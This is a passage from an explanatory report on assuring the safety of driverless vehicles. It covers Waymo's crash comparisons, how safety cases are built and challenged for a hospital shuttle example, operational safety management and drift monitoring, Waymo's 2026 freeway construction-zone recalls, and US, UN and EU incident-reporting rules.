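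Companies report crashes to a federal agency that can penalise omissions, but outsiders cannot check the companies' mileage. Even the IIHS team had to use Waymo's figures. But for overstated mileage to account for the entire 68 per cent reduction the team found, Waymo would have had to drive only 16 million miles and report 50 million.

The human average may also be too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but do not show how they compare with the UN's competent and careful driver.

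### Tesla and Chinese operators

No such comparison is possible yet for Tesla. According to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, and the IIHS study did not include them. At the human rate in that study, about 1.5 police-reported crashes would be expected over that distance. Even a record of no crashes would be weak evidence, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about a fifth of the time.

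Other companies publish little or no mileage, and the United States has no national requirement to report it. Jang's method doesn't require mileage, so it can include these companies, but it compares only the mix of crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. The ratio was similar when the dominant operator was excluded, though the uncertainty interval was wide. An operator could have this pattern and still crash more often than human drivers do.

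American data are even less informative about the Chinese companies, whose main fleets run in China. A Pony.ai crash described by the California State Assembly shows why road miles cannot replace fault analysis. In October 2021, one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function had apparently mistaken a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Pony.ai has since moved its operations to China, where the US crash reports used in the Waymo comparisons do not cover them.

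## Writing and reviewing the safety case

The shuttle's team now has a hazard analysis, data records, proofs and test reports. It still has to write the safety case, which explains why this evidence shows that the shuttle is safe enough for this site. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) observes that car makers used to make their case by collecting the documents that standards require, which is no longer enough for automated driving. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) reports that developers have often written the case at the end of a project. That would be too late for the shuttle, because if the team had tested the camera and the lidar on different people, it could not work out afterwards how often both miss the same person.

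### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim without support is an assumption. "The shuttle is safe enough" is too vague to test, so the writer breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly.

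Engineers usually draw the result as a tree, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, claims are "goals", the reasoning that divides them is a "strategy", and the evidence is a "solution". GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, has fewer symbols but stricter rules for each step. Bloomfield and colleagues list five permitted steps, which they call blocks:

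| Block | Use in the shuttle's case |
|---|---|
| Concretion (make a claim precise) | "Safe enough" becomes "at most one collision per million operating hours" |
| Decomposition (divide a claim) | One claim covers brake failure and another covers undetected people |
| Substitution (swap in an equivalent object) | Results for the network on the developers' computer stand for the copy in the vehicle |
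| Calculation or proof | The collision rate follows from the miss rates of the two channels |
| Evidence incorporation | A test report supports the claim about the camera |

Each block needs a side claim that justifies the step. For the substitution, the side claim is that both copies of the network detect the same people. Writers often leave side claims out of the diagram to keep it short, but in a real case they have to state and justify them. Neither notation improves the evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that a GSN diagram can reveal missing evidence but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

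### A fragment of the shuttle's case

The table follows one line of the argument from the top claim down to the test reports.

| Claim | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Within its operating limits, the shuttle has at most one collision per million operating hours | Division by hazard into C2 and C3 |
| C2 | Brake failure causes at most 0.01 collisions per million hours | Analysis of hardware failures |
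| C3 | Undetected people account for at most one collision per million hours | Division by channel into C4, C5 and C6, with two people in the path per hour |
| C4 | The camera detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 | Test report: 2,995 people, none missed |
| C5 | The lidar function misses at most 1 person in 2,000 | Test report: 5,990 people, none missed |
| **C6 (weakest)** | The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the lidar misses | Design description: the sensors work on different principles |

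C3 depends completely on C6, the claim that the channels fail independently. If the camera misses 5 per cent of the people the lidar misses, the collision rate is 50 times the target even though C4 and C5 are both true. Tests support C4 and C5, but the only evidence for C6 is a description of how the sensors were built. A complete case would have many more branches, for example for driving outside the operating limits.

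### Attacking the case with defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. The shuttle's case has one that can be found without engineering knowledge. Dividing C1 into C2 and C3 relies on the side claim that C1 must be true if C2 and C3 are. That side claim is false because 0.01 and 1 add up to 1.01, slightly more than the allowance of 1. Better test results for C4 and C5 will not remove the excess, because the team gave C3 the whole allowance and left nothing for the brakes.

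An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Some concern the evidence. A reviewer should ask which version of the network the team tested, because if the developers retrained it afterwards, the test report describes a different detector. The reviewer should also ask how the testers knew the camera had missed nobody, since labelling errors can hide a detector's failures.

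Other undercutting defeaters concern the inference from evidence to claim. Even if the design description behind C6 is accurate, the channels may not fail independently, because a person half hidden by a parked van is hard for both sensors to detect.

The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design or the claim, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt and decide whether to accept it. Testing C6 as it stands would take about 6 million people, but the team could put up the fence that cuts demands to one every 50 hours and replace C6 with a weaker claim, that the camera misses at most 9 per cent of the people the lidar misses. Undetected people would then cause at most 0.9 collisions per million hours, which leaves part of the allowed collision rate for brake failures.

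To support the weaker claim with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need to find 32 people whom the lidar missed and show that the camera detected all of them. That means observing about 64,000 people, nearly a hundredth of the earlier number. But if the camera actually misses 5 per cent of the people the lidar misses, it would pass this test only about one time in five, so the team should plan a longer test that allows a few misses. The team also has to check that the people who get past the fence are no harder to detect than those in the test.

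People who built a system are badly placed to think of defeaters for it. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim, and they had outside experts look for weaknesses in their own templates at two workshops.

### Assurance 2.0

In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter version of this method, called Assurance 2.0. Writers must build the argument from the five blocks, state every side claim, and keep the defeaters and their answers in the case so that a later reviewer can see which doubts the team considered.

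Assurance 2.0 also assesses how well each piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A camera that misses 1 person in 10,000 would pass the 2,995-person test 74 per cent of the time, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass it 5 per cent of the time, so a pass is about 15 times as likely with the better camera. The design description behind C6 would be the same whether the overlap between the channels was 0.1 or 5 per cent, so it doesn't help to choose between those figures.

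Some researchers want to go further and calculate a single level of confidence in the top claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such techniques in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and colleagues call combining doubts "very much a research topic" and expect most teams to judge their combined effect qualitatively. A list of the three or four most important doubts is more useful to the hospital than a statement that the case is 93 per cent convincing.

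### UL 4600's prompts and indicators

UL 4600 helps reviewers think of what is missing from a safety case. The standard consists largely of prompts, which are topics for the case to address, along with examples and common pitfalls. A company must address every mandatory prompt. It may omit a required prompt only if it cannot apply to the product, and a highly recommended one if it gives a reason. The rest are optional. A prompt about unusual road users might lead the shuttle's team to think of the motorised stretcher. The danger is that a team answers each prompt in a sentence and treats the finished list as proof of safety.

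UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. Each has a threshold, and crossing it means the claim may be false. If C4 is true, the camera should miss no more than about 20 people in 10,000 operating hours on average. Even at that rate, a count of 30 or more would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so 30 is a reasonable threshold.

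The shuttle can record a camera miss when the lidar detects the person. It cannot record the cases that matter for C6, where both channels miss the person. To find those, the team needs a source outside the vehicle, such as fixed cameras at the crossings or reports from staff who had to jump aside.

### What the UN rules require

Both UN instruments on automated driving make the safety case central, although the one for type approval is not yet in force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a documented case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. In Sidley's summary of the January draft, the case must show that the manufacturer has defined its safety objectives, identified and reduced the hazards, and validated the system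 for its intended scope, and that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main US car industry group, went through the same draft paragraph by paragraph. The safety case has three parts: a description of the system, a safety concept, and the argument itself. Someone independent must review it. The authority then audits the company's safety management system, assesses its test tracks and simulators, examines the safety case, and may run its own confirmatory tests.

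The evidence a manufacturer supplies depends on the kind of requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, it can supply a table of every test it ran. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* explains that general requirements have no comparable metric, so the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle meets them, support the argument with numbers, and describe how the vehicle responds in relevant scenarios.

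One of the draft's general requirements is that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision. A probabilistic claim, such as at most one collision per million hours, cannot establish that. The Alliance wanted a test of unreasonable risk instead, because no vehicle can avoid someone who steps out a metre ahead. Until an authority explains what it counts as causing a collision, the shuttle's team needs a separate argument about which collisions would be the shuttle's fault.

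Guidance with examples is being drafted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets explanations beside the regulatory text. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The regulation could take effect at the end of January, so the first applicants may have only draft guidance to work from.

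A proposed explanation of the confirmatory tests, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors use the safety claims in the case to help pick scenarios. They could run tests in simulation, and could test inside, at the edge of or outside the operating limits. An assessor who had read the shuttle's case could test C6 directly by putting a half-hidden dummy in the road at the minimum visibility of 30 metres. A few such tests can expose a bad claim, but confirming a miss rate would take far more.

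### Cases that companies have published

Robotaxi and truck companies have published parts of their safety cases. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, released its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora divides each of these into more detailed claims. In 2025 it announced that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston.

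Waymo's 2023 paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* groups hazards into those arising from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and operations in service. It also describes how the company checks that its own arguments are credible.

Outsiders can learn from both documents what the companies think they have to show, but not whether they have shown it. Aurora's public framework lists claims without the supporting evidence, and Waymo's paper explains a method but doesn't include the finished case for a particular release. To assess a claim like C6, a reviewer would also need the numerical threshold, the test result, and the objections that the company considered and could not fully answer, and neither document includes these. Waymo's crash data provide some of the missing evidence, but only for versions that have already been on the road.

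AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, wants companies to publish summaries of their safety cases and update them periodically. The Alliance is concerned about trade secrets and asks for redacted public versions where appropriate. These positions are close, since the hospital could publish claims C1 to C6 with their thresholds and remaining doubts without revealing the design of the lidar.

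### Safety cases for general AI models

AI companies and researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why conventional safety cases fit AI systems badly. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, so they cannot list its abilities in advance. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to test against. And when a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may change that model without notice, which invalidates the evidence in the safety case.

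Their response is a set of reusable templates, with types of claim, argument and evidence to choose from. When there are no known right answers to check the system against, one template argues instead that the new system is no riskier than what it replaces. The shuttle would be compared with the old minibus service, and a reviewer should ask whether anyone showed that the minibuses were safe. Other templates link the case to live measurements and require a new review when the model changes.

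These ideas would help with a vehicle that contains a bought-in language model, but so far there is little evidence for them. Lee and colleagues' worked example is a government system that evaluates tenders, where a mistake costs money but doesn't kill anyone. Some proposals for the most capable models also rest on an inability claim, such as the claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Such a claim may not hold for the next model, whereas the physics behind the shuttle's stopping distance does not change.

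### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The most damaging evidence against safety cases is the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from that pipe was among them.

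Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who operate the equipment, rather than outside contractors, write them. The shuttle's operator could apply this by asking the porters, who know where patients step out between ambulances.

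Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, argued in 2011 that safety cases have a more basic problem than poor execution. A team asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will notice less of the evidence that it is not. She proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defeaters partly address this problem because they make the search for objections part of the method, but they work only if somebody wants to find them. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date can fill a case with objections that are easy to answer. It is better to have people who gain nothing from approval do the search, and to treat a case with no unresolved doubts as a warning sign.

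There is also little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined the question for NASA in 2017, drawing on more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. They found claimed benefits and reasons to expect them, but few direct measurements of the effect on safety. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and serious leaks later declined. Operators changed equipment, management and inspections in the same period, so nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed.

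Defenders of safety cases can fairly answer that accidents are too rare to study in a controlled trial, and that most safety standards have no better evidence. But this doesn't justify the lack of smaller experiments. Researchers could plant known mistakes in a set of documents, give some reviewers a structured safety case and others the same material without one, and count the mistakes each group finds.

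### What independent assessment needs

If a manufacturer writes its own safety case and is the only judge of it, the case is merely the manufacturer's promise that its product is safe. Consumer Reports warned US regulators about safety cases that function as "unreviewed self-attestations", and asked for an agency evaluation, independent expert verification or something equally strong. AAMVA also wants third-party review. Requiring an independent signature is not enough, however. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, signed off BAE's work without having read the reports.

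An assessor needs access to more than the finished document. For the shuttle, the assessor also needs the raw recordings, the software version history, the failed tests, and a vehicle to test. Manufacturers worry about leaks, and the Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements and limits on what they must disclose. Confidentiality agreements are reasonable, but limits on disclosure are riskier because the manufacturer would decide which evidence the assessor can use against it.

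Finding skilled assessors is harder than getting them access. An assessor must understand machine learning, statistics and braking systems well enough to notice that no test supports C6. According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction can yet assess cases in the depth the UN draft envisages, and the draft does not specify what qualifications the independent reviewer should have. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but its observation is also an argument for hiring and training assessors. Mutual recognition extends the problem to other countries. When Switzerland asked whether the UN regulation's competence requirements bind every approval authority, Britain explained that they bind only the authority that grants an approval. A country that later accepts the vehicle therefore depends on the skill of an authority it did not choose.

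Assessors also need the authority to stop a launch. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers if they are organisationally separate, as ISO 26262 does, and prefers audits to approval before deployment. Internal reviewers know the product and can start early, but their employer can overrule them. The hospital would do best to have the manufacturer's own reviewers check the detail and an outside assessor make the decision. The hospital should pay the outside assessor, and only the hospital should be able to dismiss them. The Alliance says the draft doesn't settle who is liable if a reviewer approves a case and a fault comes to light later, so the contract should.

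### Cases that language models write or review

Large safety cases run to hundreds of pages, so companies have a reason to hand the writing to AI. Yu and colleagues present an algorithm that assembles a case from a hazard analysis and a library of argument patterns. This method saves work and keeps the structure consistent, but any hazard missing from the analysis will also be missing from the case.

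In a 2023 study, Mithila Sivakumar, Alvine Belle and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to write safety cases, compared them with existing ones, and judged the results moderately accurate. In 2024, Usman Gohar and colleagues had language models look for defeaters in two cases, one for equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for small drones. The models found defeaters that experts had already identified and some plausible new ones. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers reviewing complete cases in GSN. Current models are far more capable than those of 2023 and 2024, so the two earlier studies probably understate what models can do now.

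Using a language model to search for defeaters is safer than using it to draft the case. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a good one may reveal a hazard. When a model drafts the case, its mistakes can end up in the argument for running the vehicle, and fluent writing is no longer evidence that an engineer thought about the problem. A second model is not a fully independent check, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Neither human nor AI reviewers can tell from the text alone whether the developers retrained the network after the test. They have to compare the test report with the version history.

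Before relying on a reviewer, the team can test it by planting mistakes in a copy of the shuttle's safety case, such as a wrong unit or a test report for an old version. If the team plants 20 mistakes and an AI reviewer finds 16, it is catching about four in five. If it also finds 12 genuine mistakes, there are probably about 15 in total, so about three remain. This estimate is too low if the genuine mistakes are harder to find than the planted ones, as a hidden dependence between two channels would be.

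## Managing safety in operation

The hospital's safety case describes one version of the shuttle on one version of the site. Both will change, so the operator needs a routine for noticing when a claim in the case is no longer true. In most transport industries this routine is a safety management system (SMS).

### The four parts

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, divides an SMS into four parts.

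| Part | In an airline | For the shuttle's learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A named executive answers for safety, and staff know who may accept which risks | The safety manager, not the team that trained the model, approves each new version |
| Risk management | Staff look for hazards before a change, such as a new route, and decide how to control them | The team reviews the hazards of each retrained model before release |
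| Assurance | The airline checks flight data, staff reports and audits to see whether its controls work | The operator compares missed people, monitor activations and near misses with set limits |
| Promotion | Staff receive training and hear what others have learned | Porters and remote assistants learn what the new version does differently |

US aviation rules require an airline to repeat its risk management when it revises a system, and when monitoring reveals a new hazard or a control that doesn't work. A retrained detector is a revised system even if the camera, computer and code are unchanged.

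The policy should make it easier to restrict the shuttle than to lift a restriction. Any controller or porter should be able to stop the fleet on suspicion, since a mistaken stop interrupts service for an hour. Restarting should require the safety manager's signature and evidence that someone has found and removed the cause.

### Who audits the system

European railway companies must show an authority that their safety management system (SMS) is satisfactory before they may run trains. They then receive a safety certificate that lasts at most five years, and the authority supervises them throughout. Aviation regulators likewise inspect an airline's SMS as part of overseeing its licence to operate.

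The UN's 2026 instruments on automated driving apply the same idea to vehicle manufacturers. They build on UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule, which already requires manufacturers to show that they have working processes for managing safety from design to the end of a vehicle's life. These processes include arrangements with suppliers, monitoring of vehicles in use, and regular independent internal audits.

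A good auditor would trace one past update of the shuttle's detector from the first report of a problem to the release, asking who approved it and what they knew. Such an audit can show that the company followed its process, but not that the fix works.

The United States has no comparable federal audit before a robotaxi service starts, but California's April 2026 rules add stricter "safety readiness criteria" for permits, more data reporting and new enforcement tools, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

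### Warnings before a collision

Ten shuttles that ran day and night and exactly met the target would average one collision every 11 years. Collisions are therefore too rare to guide daily decisions, and the operator needs leading indicators, which are measurements that change before anyone gets hurt.

The best indicator for the shuttle is the number of people the lidar detects but the camera misses. The safety case sets a limit of 30 in 10,000 operating hours, but ten shuttles need six weeks to cover that many hours, which is too slow to catch a bad update. A weekly limit would catch one sooner. The fleet encounters about 3,360 people a week, and a detector that just meets its requirement misses three or four of them. If the alarm is set to go off at nine misses in a week, that detector would trigger it by chance about once in two and a half years. If the miss rate tripled, the alarm would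 have about a two-in-three chance of going off in the first week.

This indicator can fall while the shuttle becomes more dangerous, because a dirty or worn lidar detects fewer of the people the camera missed. The operator should also count the people the camera detects but the lidar misses, and drive each shuttle past a dummy at regular intervals.

Monitor activations are just as ambiguous, because a rise can mean that the network is driving worse or that someone made the monitor more sensitive. Staff reports of near misses cover cases that neither sensor recorded, such as a nurse jumping aside, but staff stop filing them if managers reward departments for having few. Many airlines run confidential reporting schemes for this reason.

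### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in the data a learned component receives, or in what those data mean. One common measure compares the share p of the data that used to fall in each category with the share q that falls in it now, and adds up the results:

index = sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Suppose 20 per cent of the shuttle's training images were dark, 50 per cent medium and 30 per cent bright, and in November the shares are 35, 45 and 20 per cent. The index is then 0.13. Lenders use the index to check credit models, and their rule of thumb is that anything above 0.1 is worth investigating and anything above 0.25 is a major change.

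The index reflects longer nights, but it does not measure whether the detector misses more people in the dark. It can also fail to register a more important change. Suppose the hospital buys motorised stretchers, 1 in 1,000 people in the shuttle's path is now lying on one, and the detector misses all of them. The detector's miss rate doubles, but the index does not move because the images are as bright as before. Even the weekly limit of nine would take about a month to trip, on average. A person who looked at the image of every miss would see three or four stretchers in the first week. The operator should therefore have a person review each miss, and use the statistics to decide when to look more closely.

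### Retraining without breaking something else

Once the team has found the stretchers, it retrains the detector with pictures of them. The team then has to do regression testing, which checks that the new version still finds everyone the old one found.

The team should compare which people each version of a detector misses, as well as the average miss rates. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 10,000 recorded people and the new one misses 8. The new version may have detected six of those ten but missed four people the old one detected. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur 38 per cent of the time, so the test provides little evidence of an improvement. The four newly missed people are more informative, and if all four use wheelchairs, the team should not release the update.

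Each version needs to be compared with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. If ten successive updates each raised the miss rate by 10 per cent, too small an increase for most tests to detect, the rate would end up 2.6 times as high.

Recordings make regression tests easy to run, but like verification data, they provide weaker evidence the more they are reused. If the team runs the 2,995-person test on 20 versions that each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the versions' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The team therefore has to keep adding new recordings.

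The most valuable recordings show people the lidar missed. The team had to observe about 64,000 people to find 32 such cases, but it can replay the camera footage of those cases to every later version of the detector. It should never use that footage for training.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version more responsibility step by step. The shuttle's detector could first run in shadow mode, without controlling the vehicle, on ten shuttles that together would meet 2,995 people in about six days. It could then drive one shuttle for a week. That shuttle would meet only 336 people, so a week without a miss would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 1 in 112. The second stage is for finding faults that shadow mode cannot reveal, such as braking that confuses pedestrians.

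Waymo also expands in stages. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. When the company opened freeways to passengers in November 2025, it started with riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Limiting the number of riders limits the harm from any fault, but rare situations then take longer to appear. Defining a stage by conditions, such as freeways with no planned roadworks, would control the risk from those situations more directly.

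Rollback means returning to the previous version. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires vehicles to be able to restore their previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails partway. Rolling back a faulty model, however, also brings back the fault that prompted the update. If the new detector no longer detects wheelchair users and the old one missed stretchers, the operator should roll back and also keep the shuttle off the stretcher routes.

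### Which changes reopen the safety case

European rail rules offer a useful test of whether a change is significant. The company considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor the change and reverse it, and what other recent changes it adds to. The last criterion prevents a company from splitting a large change into small ones that each escape review. For the shuttle, the results might look like this:

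| Change | What the team has to reopen |
|---|---|
| Map correction for a moved crossing | Tests at that crossing |
| Retrained detector, same camera and site | Claims about the camera's miss rate and its overlap with the lidar |
| New type of camera | All evidence about the detector, including its training data |
| Driving in snow | Hazard analysis, both channels, braking, and probably the approval |

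Authorities recognise new places and new hardware as changes more easily than new network weights. California's utilities commission took from 28 January to 14 August to approve Waymo's request for a wider service area and a new type of vehicle (CPUC, 2026), but a June software update that changed how Waymo's cars drive on freeways reached the whole affected fleet in 14 days. Speed is desirable when an update removes a danger, but it leaves outsiders little time to find any new danger the update introduces.

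One compromise is to approve a plan for changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices with learned components. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and needs no new approval while it stays within the plan. For the shuttle, the plan could allow retraining on new images from the same site and exclude any change to the operating limits.

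### Recalls of software

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. This counts as a recall even when no vehicle goes to a workshop. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it has no owners to notify. Its recall reports normally state that 100 per cent of the affected vehicles have the defect, since they all run the same software.

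A recall remedy can also be a restriction on operation. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect in the flooded-road recall of May 2026 was that, on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final one. The recall system requires a company to publicly report a defect and its remedy, though the company decides what to write.

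### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks in 2026 is the best-documented test of a robotaxi company's SMS. The entries up to June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and then amended on 2 July.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | – |
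| 19 April | Five more did the same | From 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee met and restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again |
| June | – | On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles; new software from 16 June, freeway service from 25 June |
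| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November; Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November |

After the April entries, the committee lifted its restriction only once it had operational measures to make the cars more aware of closures. These measures suited the Phoenix cases, in which the roadworks were planned and could have been mapped. They did not prevent the May entries. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

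The second cause shows how a fix can create new risks. If the software now gives roadworks more priority, it gives other hazards less, so regression tests have to cover those hazards too. The June remedy also improved recognition, slowed cars that might be in a construction zone, and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

Waymo's recall report is dated 12 June, four days after the board's decision (NHTSA, 2026). The 17 June version still described the remedy as a future step, although the amended report dates the first updates to 16 June. All affected cars had the software by 29 June, four days after freeway service began to resume. The amended report does not state whether only updated cars used the freeways in those four days. It also omits test results and leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, although its description of the defect partly explains the cause.

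### The freeway ban and the November recalls

California's order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to pass police who were slowing traffic on another freeway.

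Whether the last update had failed depends on the dates of events in early November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the department's date of 5 November, before the update, for three cars entering a closure on Route 101. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the federal recall report, in which three cars entered closed lanes a few days after the update. These are either two events or one event with two dates. If the recall report is right, an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes had not solved the problem within three days.

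Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles of two generations, and that staying off freeways is the interim remedy. A second recall, filed the same day, concerns officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had finished the related software update on 6 November. NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier update stopped the cars from passing school buses.

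### What the sequence shows about Waymo's SMS

Parts of the system worked. In April and May the committee met the day after the largest groups of entries and restricted service without waiting for a collision. It referred the problem to a more senior board, which asked for more information before deciding. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes the company as saying it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". Many companies would have treated 13 entries without a reported injury as minor.

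The weak point was deciding that a fix was good enough to reopen the freeways. Entries continued after the April measures, the June software and apparently the November update. The threshold for restricting service also seems to have risen. In spring Waymo restricted its cars before any regulator did, but in autumn it responded to eight incidents over five weeks with an update, and began the nationwide pause only after California's ban.

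Waymo replied that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and has pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. That rate comes mostly from driving on city streets, so it is a poor measure of the danger to road workers in closed lanes.

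Waymo's better defence is that its freeway service grew from three regions at the start to include Miami and Austin by November. The cars made 13 recorded entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. If freeway mileage had tripled in between, the June software would have cut the rate per mile by more than two-thirds. Without published figures for freeway miles or closures passed, outsiders cannot tell whether the remedy helped a lot or hardly at all.

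The entries also came in groups of five, seven and three, each on a single day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so a committee that meets the next day is too late to stop the rest of the group. An automatic rule could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car reports that it may be in a construction zone. Such a rule might have stopped most of the seven cars on 18 May if they entered at the same place.

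California wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It has set no timetable, and Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closures it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. Those encounters would have to be largely independent, so seven cars passing the same closure would count as little more than one encounter.

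## Reporting and investigating incidents

Waymo says no collisions resulted when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026. The main US reporting rule for driverless vehicles covers only crashes, so it did not require a report on any of these entries. Other operators can learn from a failure only if somebody reports it and enough records survive to explain it.

### What companies must report

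The current US rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force from June 2025 until April 2028. It applies if automated driving was on at any point from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended, so a company can't avoid a report by having the software hand over control just before impact. The company must report what it hears from any source, including the news, even before it has checked the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

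| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, a tow-away, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | NHTSA |
| NHTSA's order, other crashes | Damage above $1,000, or any lesser damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | NHTSA |
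| UN rules on automated driving | Critical occurrences, other significant events, and trends in operation | Prompt notice, then short-term and periodic reports | The approval or safety authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened |
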